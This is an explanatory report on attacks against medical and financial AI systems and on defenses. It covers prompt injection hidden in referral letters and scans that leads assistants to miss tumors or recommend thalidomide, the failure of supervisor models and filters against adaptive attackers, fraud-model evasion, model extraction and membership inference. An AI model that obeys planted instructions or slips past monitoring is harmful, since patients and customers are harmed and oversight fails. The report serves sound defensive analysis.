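An attacker without access to a model's weights can practice on a substitute model, as in the Proofpoint case. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) describes an early experiment by Papernot and colleagues, who built a substitute using only the labels the target returned. More than 84% of the inputs they then created misled the target.

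### Why images are easier to alter than payments

An X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels contains 50,176 values. If an attacker changes each value by an amount too faint to see, and each change moves the classifier's score by 0.0001 in the wrong direction, the score moves by about 5 in total, which could easily turn "urgent" into "normal". A thief who controls only five fields of a payment has to make larger changes, because five tiny ones would barely move the score.

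The fields of a financial record also have to agree with one another. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loan, whose monthly installment must match the amount, interest rate and term. A borrower can misstate their income or ask for a different amount, but can't edit the credit bureau's records. An attack that ignores these limits may produce a record of a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard, which the bank's software would reject before the model scored it.

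### Experiments on medical images

Most experiments on medical images assume that the attacker can edit the image file. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) attacked two families of image model on four medical datasets, including CheXpert chest X-rays. They concluded that success rate is an inadequate measure on its own, and that tests should also report how an attack works and what resources it needs.

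*When Background Matters* (2026) tested MedFocusLeak, an attack that does not use the target model's weights, on models that read images and write text about them. Three medical interns scored 30 altered images for each type of scan and gave MedFocusLeak 3.75 overall, compared with 3.2 and 2.8 for two older attacks, but MedFocusLeak took longer to run. The interns were comparing attacks, so their scores are poor evidence of whether a busy radiologist would notice something wrong with a scan.

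To use such an attack on the X-ray classifier, someone has to get the altered file into the hospital. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* that hospitals routinely receive scans from outside providers, sometimes on unprotected discs, which makes this easier. But a person who can replace a file on a disc could also swap in another patient's scan, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. A hospital should therefore authenticate incoming scans before it spends money on hardening the classifier.

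### Experiments on fraud and credit models

Zeng and colleagues tested how much an attacker's real-world limits matter. They trained neural networks on public datasets of loans and payments, then attacked the networks with full knowledge of their weights. The attack could change each numerical field by up to a tenth of a standard deviation. The table shows how many altered records were valid and changed the model's prediction, averaged over three runs.

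| How the attack treats the rules | Loan defaults | Online payments | Simulated card payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them; the tester discards invalid records afterward | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Repairs the record after every step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 | 17.0 |
| Repairs the record and changes only fields the attacker controls | 2,832.3 | 4.3 | 13.0 |

A bank that ran only the first test on its loan model would conclude that almost no attack works, but the last test changed the prediction for about a tenth of the roughly 26,800 loans in the test set. That count includes changes in both directions, so some may be good loans that the attack made look risky, which no applicant would want.

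The online payment model did much better when the attacker was limited to fields that could realistically be changed, because it relied heavily on information that a customer can't alter. The loan model relied on what applicants state about themselves.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also found that consistency rules protect models less than earlier researchers had thought. Those researchers had seen attacks succeed at most 60% of the time and argued that such rules make a model more robust. With a search better suited to tabular data, attacks under the same type of rules succeeded 87.6% of the time.

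None of these attacks was run against a live bank. Zeng and colleagues also acknowledge that the limit of a tenth of a standard deviation is an experimental convenience, because thieves want money and have no reason to stay within that limit.

### A payment just above the threshold

A hypothetical payment shows what a thief must give up to evade a fraud model. Suppose the model adds up weighted fields to get the log-odds of fraud (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of fraud to the probability that the payment is genuine). The score rises by 0.8 for each additional $150 in the amount and by 0.5 for each five hours later in the day, where $150 and five hours are one standard deviation of each field. A thief tries to spend $400 at 11 p.m., and the payment scores 1.2 above the blocking threshold.

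| Change | Effect on log-odds | Still above the threshold by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.2 |
| Lower the amount by one standard deviation, to $250 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| Also pay 0.8 standard deviations (four hours) earlier, at 7 p.m. | −0.4 | 0 |

The bank declines only payments above the threshold, so this one goes through.

In straight-line distance, the thief's change measures 1.28 standard deviations, close to the smallest that works, which is 1.27 (1.08 on the amount and 0.67 on the hour). But he gives up $150 of goods and, because it is already 11 p.m., has to wait 20 hours for the next 7 p.m., by which time the card's owner may have canceled the card. He might prefer to spend $175 immediately, which lowers the amount by 1.5 standard deviations and removes the whole 1.2 without changing the hour.

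The thief can get a payment past the model without knowing exactly how much to change it. Anyone can guess that small purchases look safer, and cutting the amount to $100 lowers the score by 1.6, which is more than enough. He would need to know the fields, their weights, the threshold and the payment's starting score only to calculate the exact change, so keeping the weights secret costs him money but doesn't stop him.

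The thief can't easily recover the loss by buying twice. If the scorer also counts the day's purchases on a card and adds 0.3 for each extra one, a second $250 purchase that evening will be over the threshold. The bank calculates that count itself, so he can't falsify it.

### What protects the fraud scorer

Adversarial training creates altered records during training and uses their correct labels to teach the model to classify them. Zeng and colleagues compared it with two other defenses, using attacks that changed only fields an attacker could realistically change. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well it ranked fraud or loan defaults above genuine cases while under attack.

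| Dataset | Neural network, no defense | Adversarial training | Clipping extreme values | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Online payments | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Adversarial training performed best on all three, but the researchers trained and tested the model on the same attack at the same strength. A thief who makes larger or different changes may do better. The comparison covers only performance under attack, so a bank has to measure for itself how many ordinary frauds the hardened model misses. Training also takes longer. Running a ten-step attack on every record requires roughly 11 times the usual computation, which matters to a team that retrains 40 models a week.

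Clipping moves any value more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit. It had no effect on the loan attack and made the other two models worse, probably because extreme values are sometimes a sign of fraud. The thief's $250 purchase at 7 p.m. has no extreme values, so clipping would leave it unchanged. The bank should still reject impossible records, because doing so takes almost no effort and forces attackers to search for possible ones, which is harder.

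An ensemble averages the scores of several models, in this case a neural network, a set of decision trees and a simple linear model. The ensemble did far worse than the undefended neural network on both payment datasets, although Zeng and colleagues caution that this compares different models rather than testing a defense added to the same one. On a fourth dataset, of card fraud, the ensemble did best. A bank therefore can't rely on the common assumption that an attacker would struggle to fool all the models at once, and using this ensemble means running three models for every payment.

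Rate limits restrict how often someone can probe a model. Suppose a thief wants to find the largest payment a bank will approve between $100 and $500, to the nearest $25. That range has 16 steps, so he needs only four test payments if he halves it each time. With two cards, he could make all four even under a limit of three declined payments per card. Counting attempts by device or merchant works better, but it will sometimes lock out a family that shares a tablet.

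The most durable protection is probably to give more weight to fields a thief can't change, such as a card's spending history. New customers have little history, so a bank that does this will decline more of their genuine payments.

### Instructions hidden in a patient's letter

The hospital assistant is a language model, so it receives its operator's instructions and the patient's letter as one stream of text and cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* distinguishes direct prompt injection, in which a user types the instruction, from indirect injection, in which the instruction is in something the model reads.

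A referral letter can hide instructions in white text on a white page, in invisible characters or in the file's metadata. A scanned image can carry them in faint lettering. The assistant reads these instructions even though staff see only an ordinary referral.

The hidden text can be an attack even if it doesn't look like an instruction. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a set of tests published by Amazon researchers, counts planted content as an attack if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority over. For example, a stranger's letter might state that a patient's penicillin allergy has been disproved. The assistant may then drop the allergy from its summary, even though the letter didn't tell it to.

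### Clinical tests

Clusmann and colleagues took images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers and added text telling the model to report that the organ looked healthy. They made 594 attacks on four models. GPT-4o missed 22% of the tumors in untouched images and 89% when an injection was present. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate rose from 17% to 57%. Tiny or faint text worked about as well as large, clear text on two of the models, but faint text worked less well on the other two, both Claude models.

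Making the injected text harder to see can weaken the attack. In tests on ordinary images, *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) reported a success rate of 64% with the most visible text and 18% with the least visible. A hospital can run text-recognition software on incoming images to find words that don't belong, but scans often contain legitimate labels, so the software will raise some false alarms.

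Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) report the highest attack success rate, in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*. They simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. The models gave unsafe advice in 102 of 108 conversations with injected text (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 without it. In a follow-up, injected text led GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient in all five attempts on each model. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five.

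These attackers had more power than someone who writes a letter, because they altered the patient's own messages before the model received them, as a malicious browser extension could. Attacks through documents tend to succeed less often. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which used industrial compliance documents, found that injections succeeded 57.0% of the time when they were in the source document and 73.2% when the attacker added them to the prompt. The medical tests in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) showed the same pattern for most models.

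A successful injection isn't always dangerous. In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) built 9,697 clinical test cases, 1,226 of them attacks, and graded the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. When the attack came through a retrieved document, a larger share of the failures were moderate. Measures that reduced the number of successful attacks didn't always reduce the number of severe ones, so a hospital that tracks only the success rate could choose the wrong defense. The grades call for some caution because another language model assigned them, and more than a quarter of its verdicts on attacks were unreadable, which the researchers counted as unsafe.

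Waiting for more capable models may not improve security much. DTap found that GPT-5.4 was far more useful than GPT-5.2 for medical tasks but hardly more secure. Models firmly refused direct requests to disclose personal information, but they readily accepted instructions to override a patient's allergy, since such instructions look like a clinician's judgment.

### Financial tests

In *FinVault*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models working tools and databases in 31 simulated financial settings, such as lending, insurance and payments. An attack counted as successful only if it caused a real change or violation in the system. Across 856 attacks, the success rate ranged from 6.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50.0% for Qwen3-Max.

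The lower figure understates the risk from an attacker who can try more than once. Yang and colleagues tried eight attack techniques on each of 107 weaknesses, and at least one technique worked on 26% of the weaknesses in the system that used Claude Haiku 4.5. Only a quarter of the attacks were prompt injection by the study's own classification. The rest included role-playing and impersonating someone in authority, so the results apply better to a bank's customer chatbot than to an assistant that reads letters.

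*When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026) lists identity documents, report summaries and order routing among the workflows at risk. It cites an automated attack that succeeded about 71.9% of the time on commercial agents and asserts that the method transfers directly to finance. This is plausible, but the cited result is not from a test on a bank's system.

### Filters against attackers who adapt

The simplest defense is to tell the model, in its standing instructions, to ignore commands in documents. This adds only a few words to each request, but it does very little against a determined attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two defenses of this kind. With a fixed list of attacks, the attacker's success rate was as low as 1%. When the attacker could revise each attempt after seeing the result, the rate rose above 95% for both defenses.

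More sophisticated defenses also become less effective when attackers adapt to them, though the drop is smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several on a small language model and found that the strongest attack's average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% once the attacker adapted. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a study in which adaptive attacks got past all eight defenses examined, each more than half the time. A hospital should therefore ask a vendor whether its testers adapted their attacks to the defense, and disregard a success rate based on a fixed list of attacks.

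An input filter scans each letter before the assistant reads it and blocks anything suspicious. Suppose a hospital receives 2,000 letters a day, the filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, and one real attack arrives each month. Staff would have to check about 600 harmless letters a month for a chance of finding the one attack, and each of those letters would be delayed until someone read it. Yang and colleagues found a severe trade-off of this kind in the filters they tested on financial agents.

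Filters also mainly detect text that reads like a command. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, a filter that detects and removes injections reduced the success rate of attacks on the assistant's goal to 2.4%, but attacks that planted false facts about the current situation still succeeded 12.1% of the time.

A second model that checks the first one's answer is not fully independent of it. Clusmann and colleagues added a supervisor model and told it to look for malicious content, but this didn't solve the problem for three of the four models. *Coupled or Independent?* (2026) notes that the supervisor reads the same image, so the hidden text can deceive it too. The extra call also makes every answer slower and more expensive.

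Output filters have produced the best result so far, though only on a narrow task. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) hid secrets in a model's instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each response before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

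The filter can do this because its code specifies exactly what to look for. A hospital could use the same approach to block any response that contains another patient's record number or a web address outside an approved list, with very little added delay. The check can't detect a false diagnosis, because the code has no list of false diagnoses.

Rate limits help against attackers who learn from repeated attempts. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 attempts and 66% when the attacker had the full number of attempts. The hospital has an advantage because an attacker who mails it a letter usually doesn't see the assistant's response. But if the hospital uses a commercial model, the attacker can buy access to the same model and practice on it without sending the hospital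 anything.

### Narrow tool permissions

Since an attacker will sometimes deceive the assistant, the hospital has to decide what a deceived assistant can do. Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, compared two designs of an application that writes medical reports. In the original design, one model had every tool and built its prompts from data that the user's computer could alter. The redesign split the work between several models, each with a short list of allowed tools, and kept the prompts on the server. Kearns tried 40 injections on each design with five language models.

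| Attacker's goal | Success, original design | Success, redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Make the assistant misuse a tool | 28.0% | 0% |
| Replace the report with other text | 40.0% | 0% |
| Reveal data or hidden instructions | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Change the reported Covid-19 diagnosis | 58.8% | 40.0% |

Seven attempts to misuse a tool succeeded against the original and failed against the redesign. In six of these, the model still followed the attacker's instructions, but the list of allowed tools blocked the action. The redesign's input filter accounted for at most 6 of the 43 attacks that only the redesign stopped. Report accuracy also rose from 72.5% to 86.5%. The study covers one application, with invented patients and attacks that didn't adapt to the defenses.

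*Beyond Instruction Override*, a paper from Amazon, seems to contradict this. A policy limiting which tools the assistant could use barely helped, with attacks succeeding 15.4% of the time, compared with 17.0% without any defense. The results differ because many of Kearns's attacks called for a tool the task didn't need, which such a policy blocks, while Amazon's used the expected tool with a false value. For example, a policy that lets an assistant open payment requests as part of its job can't stop it from using the wrong account number.

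Permissions therefore have to restrict values as well as tools. The table suggests limits for the hospital assistant.

| Tool | Narrow permission | What a deceived assistant could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Look up records | Only the patient whose file is open, with the staff member's own access rights | Misreport that patient's record |
| Draft messages | Only to addresses already on file; a person sends them | Draft a misleading message |
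| Open payment requests | Only to approved suppliers, with account details taken from the supplier database | Request the wrong amount for a real supplier |
| Fetch web pages or images | None | Nothing through this tool |

Under these limits, the attack that made Copilot return a false bank account would fail, because the assistant could never take account details from an email. The limits also make some work less convenient, because staff have to open both files themselves to compare two patients, and someone has to add each new supplier by hand after confirming its details.

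*Decision Hijacking* (2026) tested injections on a system that could only choose from declared actions. The attacks shifted the probabilities the system gave to different actions but seldom changed its final choice. The paper still warns that a fixed list of actions doesn't by itself make a system resistant.

A stricter design called CaMeL works out the steps from the staff member's request alone, before the assistant reads any outside text. A letter can then supply information for a step but can't add a step. CaMeL also tracks where each value came from and blocks values from going where they shouldn't. According to Kearns, it completed most tasks in a standard test with provable security, with some loss of usefulness. CaMeL would not stop a false allergy in a letter from reaching a summary, because the staff member asked for the letter to be summarized.

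### Human approval and independent facts

A person can stop a bad action even after the model has been fooled, but only if approvals are rare enough to get proper attention. Hospital staff could, for example, approve every payment request the assistant opens but not every summary it writes. If each check takes three minutes, 40 payment requests a day need two hours of staff time, while 3,000 summaries a day need 150 hours, or about 20 full-time staff.

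The approver also needs facts that the assistant didn't supply. A finance clerk who sees only the assistant's description of an invoice may approve whatever the attacker wrote. The approval screen should show the supplier's name, usual amounts and account number from the hospital's own systems beside the request. None of the clinical or financial studies above measured how often a human approver catches a deceived model, so the hospital should test this by adding harmless false requests to the queue.

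Limits in the payment system work even if both the assistant and the clerk are fooled. Suppose the system accepts at most ten payment requests a day from the assistant, each for no more than $5,000 and only for approved suppliers. At most $50,000 a day could be paid wrongly, and the hospital could ask those suppliers for a refund. A one-day delay before payment gives staff time to cancel.

Similar limits are harder to set for clinical information, where 32 of the 35 attacks that beat Kearns's redesign changed the diagnosis. The hospital can bypass the model for the facts that are most dangerous to get wrong. Ordinary code can copy allergies, current medicines and test results from the patient's record into a fixed panel above the summary, where nothing in a letter can change them. If the summary omits the penicillin allergy, the doctor will still see it before prescribing.

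## Limiting what queries reveal about the model and its training data

A competitor who collects enough of a model's answers can build a copy of it, and an outsider can sometimes learn about the patients or customers whose records were used to train it. Input filters do little to prevent this, because each query can look ordinary.

### How an attacker copies a model through its answers

Model extraction requires only the ability to query a model and see the results:

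1. The attacker collects or invents inputs, such as chest X-rays from a public collection.
2. They send the inputs to the model and record its outputs.
3. They train their own model to give the same outputs.
4. They find inputs on which the copy is uncertain, query those next, and retrain.

*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) points out that the copy doesn't need the original's architecture. Researchers usually measure the copy's fidelity, meaning how often it agrees with the original on new inputs, including those the original gets wrong. A copy that reproduces a fraud scorer's mistakes would be more useful to a card thief than one that corrects them.

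An attacker can recover some simple models exactly. A linear model with d features calculates its score, s, as follows:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The attacker chooses the features x and sees the score s, but doesn't know the d weights or the constant b, so there are d + 1 unknowns. Each query that returns an exact score gives one equation, so d + 1 queries are enough to find the unknowns if none of the equations follows from the others.

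Suppose a fraud model uses only the amount and the hour of a payment, both measured in standard deviations from the average. An average payment scores −3.0, so the intercept, b, is −3.0. Raising only the amount by one standard deviation gives −2.2, so its weight is 0.8. Raising only the hour by one standard deviation gives −2.5, so its weight is 0.5. After these three queries, the attacker can calculate the score of any payment without querying the model again. A model with 50 features would take 51 queries.

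Logistic regression, a common method in credit scoring, turns this score into a probability, p. The attacker can recover the score by calculating log(p / (1 − p)) and then solve the same equations.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tested extraction on commercial services, using models they had trained in their own accounts. They copied a logistic regression on Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds. Copying a decision tree trained on German credit data took 1,150 queries and about ten minutes on the BigML service. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At the minimum price for Google's prediction service at the time, $0.50 per thousand queries, 1,150 queries would have cost less than a dollar.

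Returning only a label makes extraction slower but doesn't prevent it. For some types of model, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries without confidence scores, and their copies still matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs.

The fraud scorer is harder to copy than these services. A thief sees only whether a payment went through, has to spend money or risk losing a stolen card on each query, and can't set the fields that the bank calculates. A fraud scorer that a company sells to merchants through an interface is much easier to copy, because a merchant can submit invented payments and read the exact scores.

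### Whether explanations make copying easier

Lenders often have to give applicants reasons for a decision, and those reasons may help someone copy the model. The review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes attacks in which explanations reduced the number of queries needed to copy a model.

In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested which part of an explanation helps an attacker. Two popular tools, SHAP and LIME, rank the features that most influenced a decision. LIME also divides each numerical feature into ranges, such as incomes between $30,000 and $45,000, and reveals the edges of the applicant's range. Across six datasets and five types of model, the rankings gave the attacker no consistent advantage. The edges raised fidelity by as much as 41 percentage points.

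Withholding LIME's edges doesn't solve the problem, because by default they are the quartiles of the background data, which an attacker with similar data can estimate. The *CUTPURSE* attack estimates the edges, generates varied queries, and searches between pairs of inputs that the model classifies differently. On numerical features, its fidelity was 16.3 points higher than an earlier attack's when that attack lacked the edges, and 7.0 points higher when it had them.

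The attacker in these tests had data from the same field, received probabilities and knew the type of model. The results also don't show that other kinds of explanation are safe. A lender that tells an applicant "you would have been approved with $2,000 more income" discloses a point near the model's decision boundary. An attacker would otherwise have to search for such a point.

### The alleged copying of commercial language models

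Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, but most commercial providers forbid competitors from distilling theirs.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) attributes more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) made larger allegations.

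| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, by Anthropic's count |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These counts come from the company making the accusation, and they don't measure how much anyone copied. Anthropic says, for example, that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected.

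Other American developers have made similar complaints. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that apparently tried to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. OpenAI made its allegations in a letter to a congressional committee. According to MeriTalk, three US agencies, including the NSA and the FBI, said in September that six Chinese companies had extracted "billions of tokens" from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies named StepFun, which isn't in Anthropic's table, but not Xiaomi.

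The accusations are disputed. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who calls them an attempt to hold back China's AI industry. SenseTime is among those Anthropic accused in September. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that the American companies have themselves been accused of training on other people's data without permission.

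This copying can expose a hospital's data even when the hospital only uses a commercial model and isn't the target. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. It also says that some resellers of model access save conversations and sell them. A hospital should therefore know every company that handles its assistant's prompts, and its contract should forbid forwarding the prompts to anyone else.

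### Using a copied fraud model to practice evasion

A thief with a copy of the fraud scorer can test thousands of payments on their own computer. They can then send the bank only the few that the copy approves, so a limit on declined payments no longer hinders the thief.

An inexact copy of a model can still help an attacker. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* trained a small neural network to imitate the probabilities returned by each of three detectors of malicious network traffic. The researchers used the network to choose small changes to traffic records, then tested the altered records on the original detectors. In most settings, these changes fooled the detectors more often than random changes of the same maximum size. The comparison matters because a fragile model might fail on almost any change. However, the researchers could alter every field in a record, which a card thief can't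 do to a transaction record.

The bank can make a stolen copy less useful by replacing the model, but weekly retraining on similar data may not change the model enough. To test this, the bank could train a copy of last month's model, use the copy to design payments that evade detection, and check how many still get past the current model.

### What a model can reveal about its training data

Membership inference works because a model is often more confident about records it has trained on. The attacker trains several comparison models, some with the target's record and some without it. Suppose the models trained on the record give the correct label a probability of about 0.98, while the others give it about 0.80. If a hospital's model gives 0.97, it probably trained on the record.

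Whether that matters depends on who else was in the training data. If the X-ray classifier was trained on everyone scanned at a hospital, membership reveals only that a person had a scan there. But if a model was trained only on patients with one disease, as in the earlier rare-disease example, membership reveals the diagnosis, even if the attacker's copy of the record doesn't mention it. A bank would have the same problem with a model trained only on customers who had defaulted.

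Model inversion works backward from a model's output to a hidden input. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) studied a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Someone who knew a patient's dose and basic details could use the model to better guess the patient's genes. Removing that patient from the training data might not help much, because the model has learned how genes affect the dose in general.

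The most direct leak occurs when a language model reproduces memorized passages from its training text verbatim, which is more likely for passages that appeared many times. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and checked 1,800 samples that they suspected contained memorized text. They confirmed that 604 did, and the memorized text included one person's contact details. Unlike membership inference, this attack can reveal information about people the attacker had never heard of.

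Stealing a model can make these attacks stronger. Tramèr and colleagues note that many inversion attacks work better when the attacker has the model's weights. Some models store training records as part of their parameters, so copying the model copies the records too.

### How to judge a membership attack

An attack's average accuracy is a poor measure of the danger to any one person. Suppose an attack correctly flags 2% of the members of the training set and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members. If half the people tested are members, its accuracy is about 51%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But among 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, it would flag about 20 members and one non-member, so about 95% of the people it flagged would be members.

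The same attack is much less useful against a large population. Among 10,000 people, of whom 100 are members, it would flag two members and about ten non-members, so the attacker would be wrong five times out of six. A test report should therefore give both the share of members found at a low false-positive rate and the likely share of members among the people an attacker would test.

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022), Carlini, Chien and colleagues argued for judging these attacks by the share of training examples they identify at a low false-positive rate. Their attack on a model trained on everyday photographs identified about 8% of the training examples at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

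*Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) tested an attack on models trained on medical notes. The attack compared the target model's score for each note with a second model's. It ranked a random member above a random non-member 90% of the time, against 66% for an earlier attack. At a 1% false-positive rate, it was 51 times as powerful as the earlier attack, but an attacker testing the 10,000 people above would still wrongly identify about 99 of them as members.

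An attacker who already has someone's medical note also has little reason to run this test, because the note probably contains the diagnosis. Getting the note out of the model is harder. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) tried simple ways of recovering patients' conditions from a similar model. They had little success but warned that better methods might work. That model fills in missing words, while the hospital assistant writes whole passages, so the hospital can't rely on the result if it fine-tunes the assistant on patient letters.

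The risk also depends on the size of the model and its training set. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran strong attacks on language models trained on very large datasets and found that they worked, but with limited success in practical settings. A small model trained for many rounds on a few thousand patients' records is probably at greater risk.

There is less evidence for financial models because banks seldom publish such tests. In the nearest well-known experiment, which used retail purchases, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2017) reported that their attack had a median accuracy of 94% against a model built with Google's service and 74% against one built with Amazon's. These averages come from tests with equal numbers of members and non-members, so they don't show how the attack would perform on a bank's whole customer base.

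A demonstrated leak is a realistic threat if an outsider could get the access the attack needs, could plausibly have the target's record, and would learn something new from finding out that the record was in the training data. An attack that needs exact probabilities from a model used only by radiologists doesn't meet the first condition unless the attacker is an insider. If a language model prints a patient's letter in reply to an ordinary question, the threat is realistic regardless of the model's average leakage rate.

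### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the result of training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let M be a training method that includes some randomness. M satisfies pure differential privacy if, for every set S of possible models:

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. A smaller ε means the two datasets produce more similar results, so the finished model gives weaker evidence about whether the record was used.

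Suppose an attacker initially thinks there is an even chance that a record was used to train the model. Seeing the model can raise those odds to at most e^ε to 1, which is a confidence of e^ε / (1 + e^ε). This maximum is about 73% if ε is 1 and about 99.97% if ε is 8, so an ε of 8 barely limits the attacker's confidence.

The limit also depends on what the attacker believed beforehand. If only 1% of the people tested were members, an ε of 1 caps the attacker's confidence at about 2.7%, while an ε of 8 allows about 97%. These are worst cases, and real attacks usually fall well short of them.

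A reviewer should check what counts as one record. If a patient contributed four scans and the guarantee covers a single scan with an ε of 1, the patient's ε can be as high as 4, which raises the 73% cap to about 98%. Most differentially private neural network training uses a looser version of the definition, in which a second number, δ (delta), allows a small departure from the bound, so the percentages above don't apply exactly.

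Differential privacy doesn't hide general facts, such as the effect of a gene on a warfarin dose. It also doesn't stop a competitor from copying the model.

### What privacy costs in accuracy

The usual method for differentially private training limits how far each record can push the model's weights, then adds random noise to the total. This affects small patient groups most. Suppose each patient can contribute at most 1 to a change in a weight, and the noise is typically about 20. If 400 patients with pneumonia push the weight in the same direction, they contribute up to 400, which outweighs the noise. Five patients with a rare disease contribute at most 5, so the noise hides what the model could have learned from them.

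The medical evidence on small groups is mixed. In *Chasing Your Long Tails*, Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2021) tested private training on chest X-ray classification and the prediction of deaths in hospital. It lowered accuracy sharply and gave large demographic groups disproportionate influence over the predictions.

Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024) had better results with 193,311 chest X-rays. Private training at an ε of about 8 lowered a standard accuracy score from about 0.90 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It mostly didn't worsen differences in accuracy by age, sex or other illnesses. The larger dataset may explain part of the improvement, but age and sex groups are still big compared with the number of patients with a rare disease. The X-ray supplier should therefore measure missed findings separately for each condition and not rely on the average.

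A small loss of accuracy can also matter more in some uses than in others. Fredrikson and colleagues simulated clinical trials of the warfarin model and found that privacy budgets strict enough to stop their inversion attack raised patients' risk of stroke, bleeding and death. When an X-ray classifier only reorders a reading list, a radiologist has more opportunity to catch its mistakes.

Ziller and colleagues argue in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (2024) that hospitals should at least use very large privacy budgets. In their tests, these budgets barely reduced accuracy and still prevented attackers from reconstructing training images. That is a good reason to add some noise even when strict privacy would reduce accuracy too much. But budgets this large make the formal limit on membership inference meaningless, so the hospital has to test the model against that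 attack.

### Comparing the other controls

| Control | Effect on model copying | Effect on training data leaks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarser outputs | Raises the number of queries | Weakens attacks that need exact scores | Users lose useful detail |
| Authentication | Links queries to a customer | Discourages casual attackers | Stolen and false accounts |
| Query limits | Slow copying down | Little effect on a few targeted queries | Many accounts, or a patient customer |
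| Extraction detection | Can stop a campaign partway | May catch repeated probing | Mixed traffic and false alarms |
| Watermarking | Helps prove copying afterward | None | The mark may not survive in the copy |
| Protection of stored weights | Stops direct theft, not querying | Denies attackers the strongest attacks | Anyone who runs the model needs access |

Coarser outputs lose the least usefulness where users don't need exact scores. The X-ray supplier could return "urgent" or "routine" instead of a probability to six decimal places. This won't stop every membership attack, because an attacker can submit many slightly altered copies of a record and see how often the label changes, which reveals roughly how confident the model is, as Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2021).

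Query limits work poorly on their own. Anthropic says Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That averages fewer than 860 per account, or about one every 100 seconds, a rate that could come from a busy programmer. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another group.

The X-ray supplier has an easier task because it knows its customers. If a hospital normally submits 200 scans a day and the limit is 400, a rival using that hospital's account could add only 200 a day and would need 250 days to label 50,000 scans. But a hospital secretly helping a rival could record the answers to its own patients' scans and collect 73,000 in a year without exceeding its normal volume.

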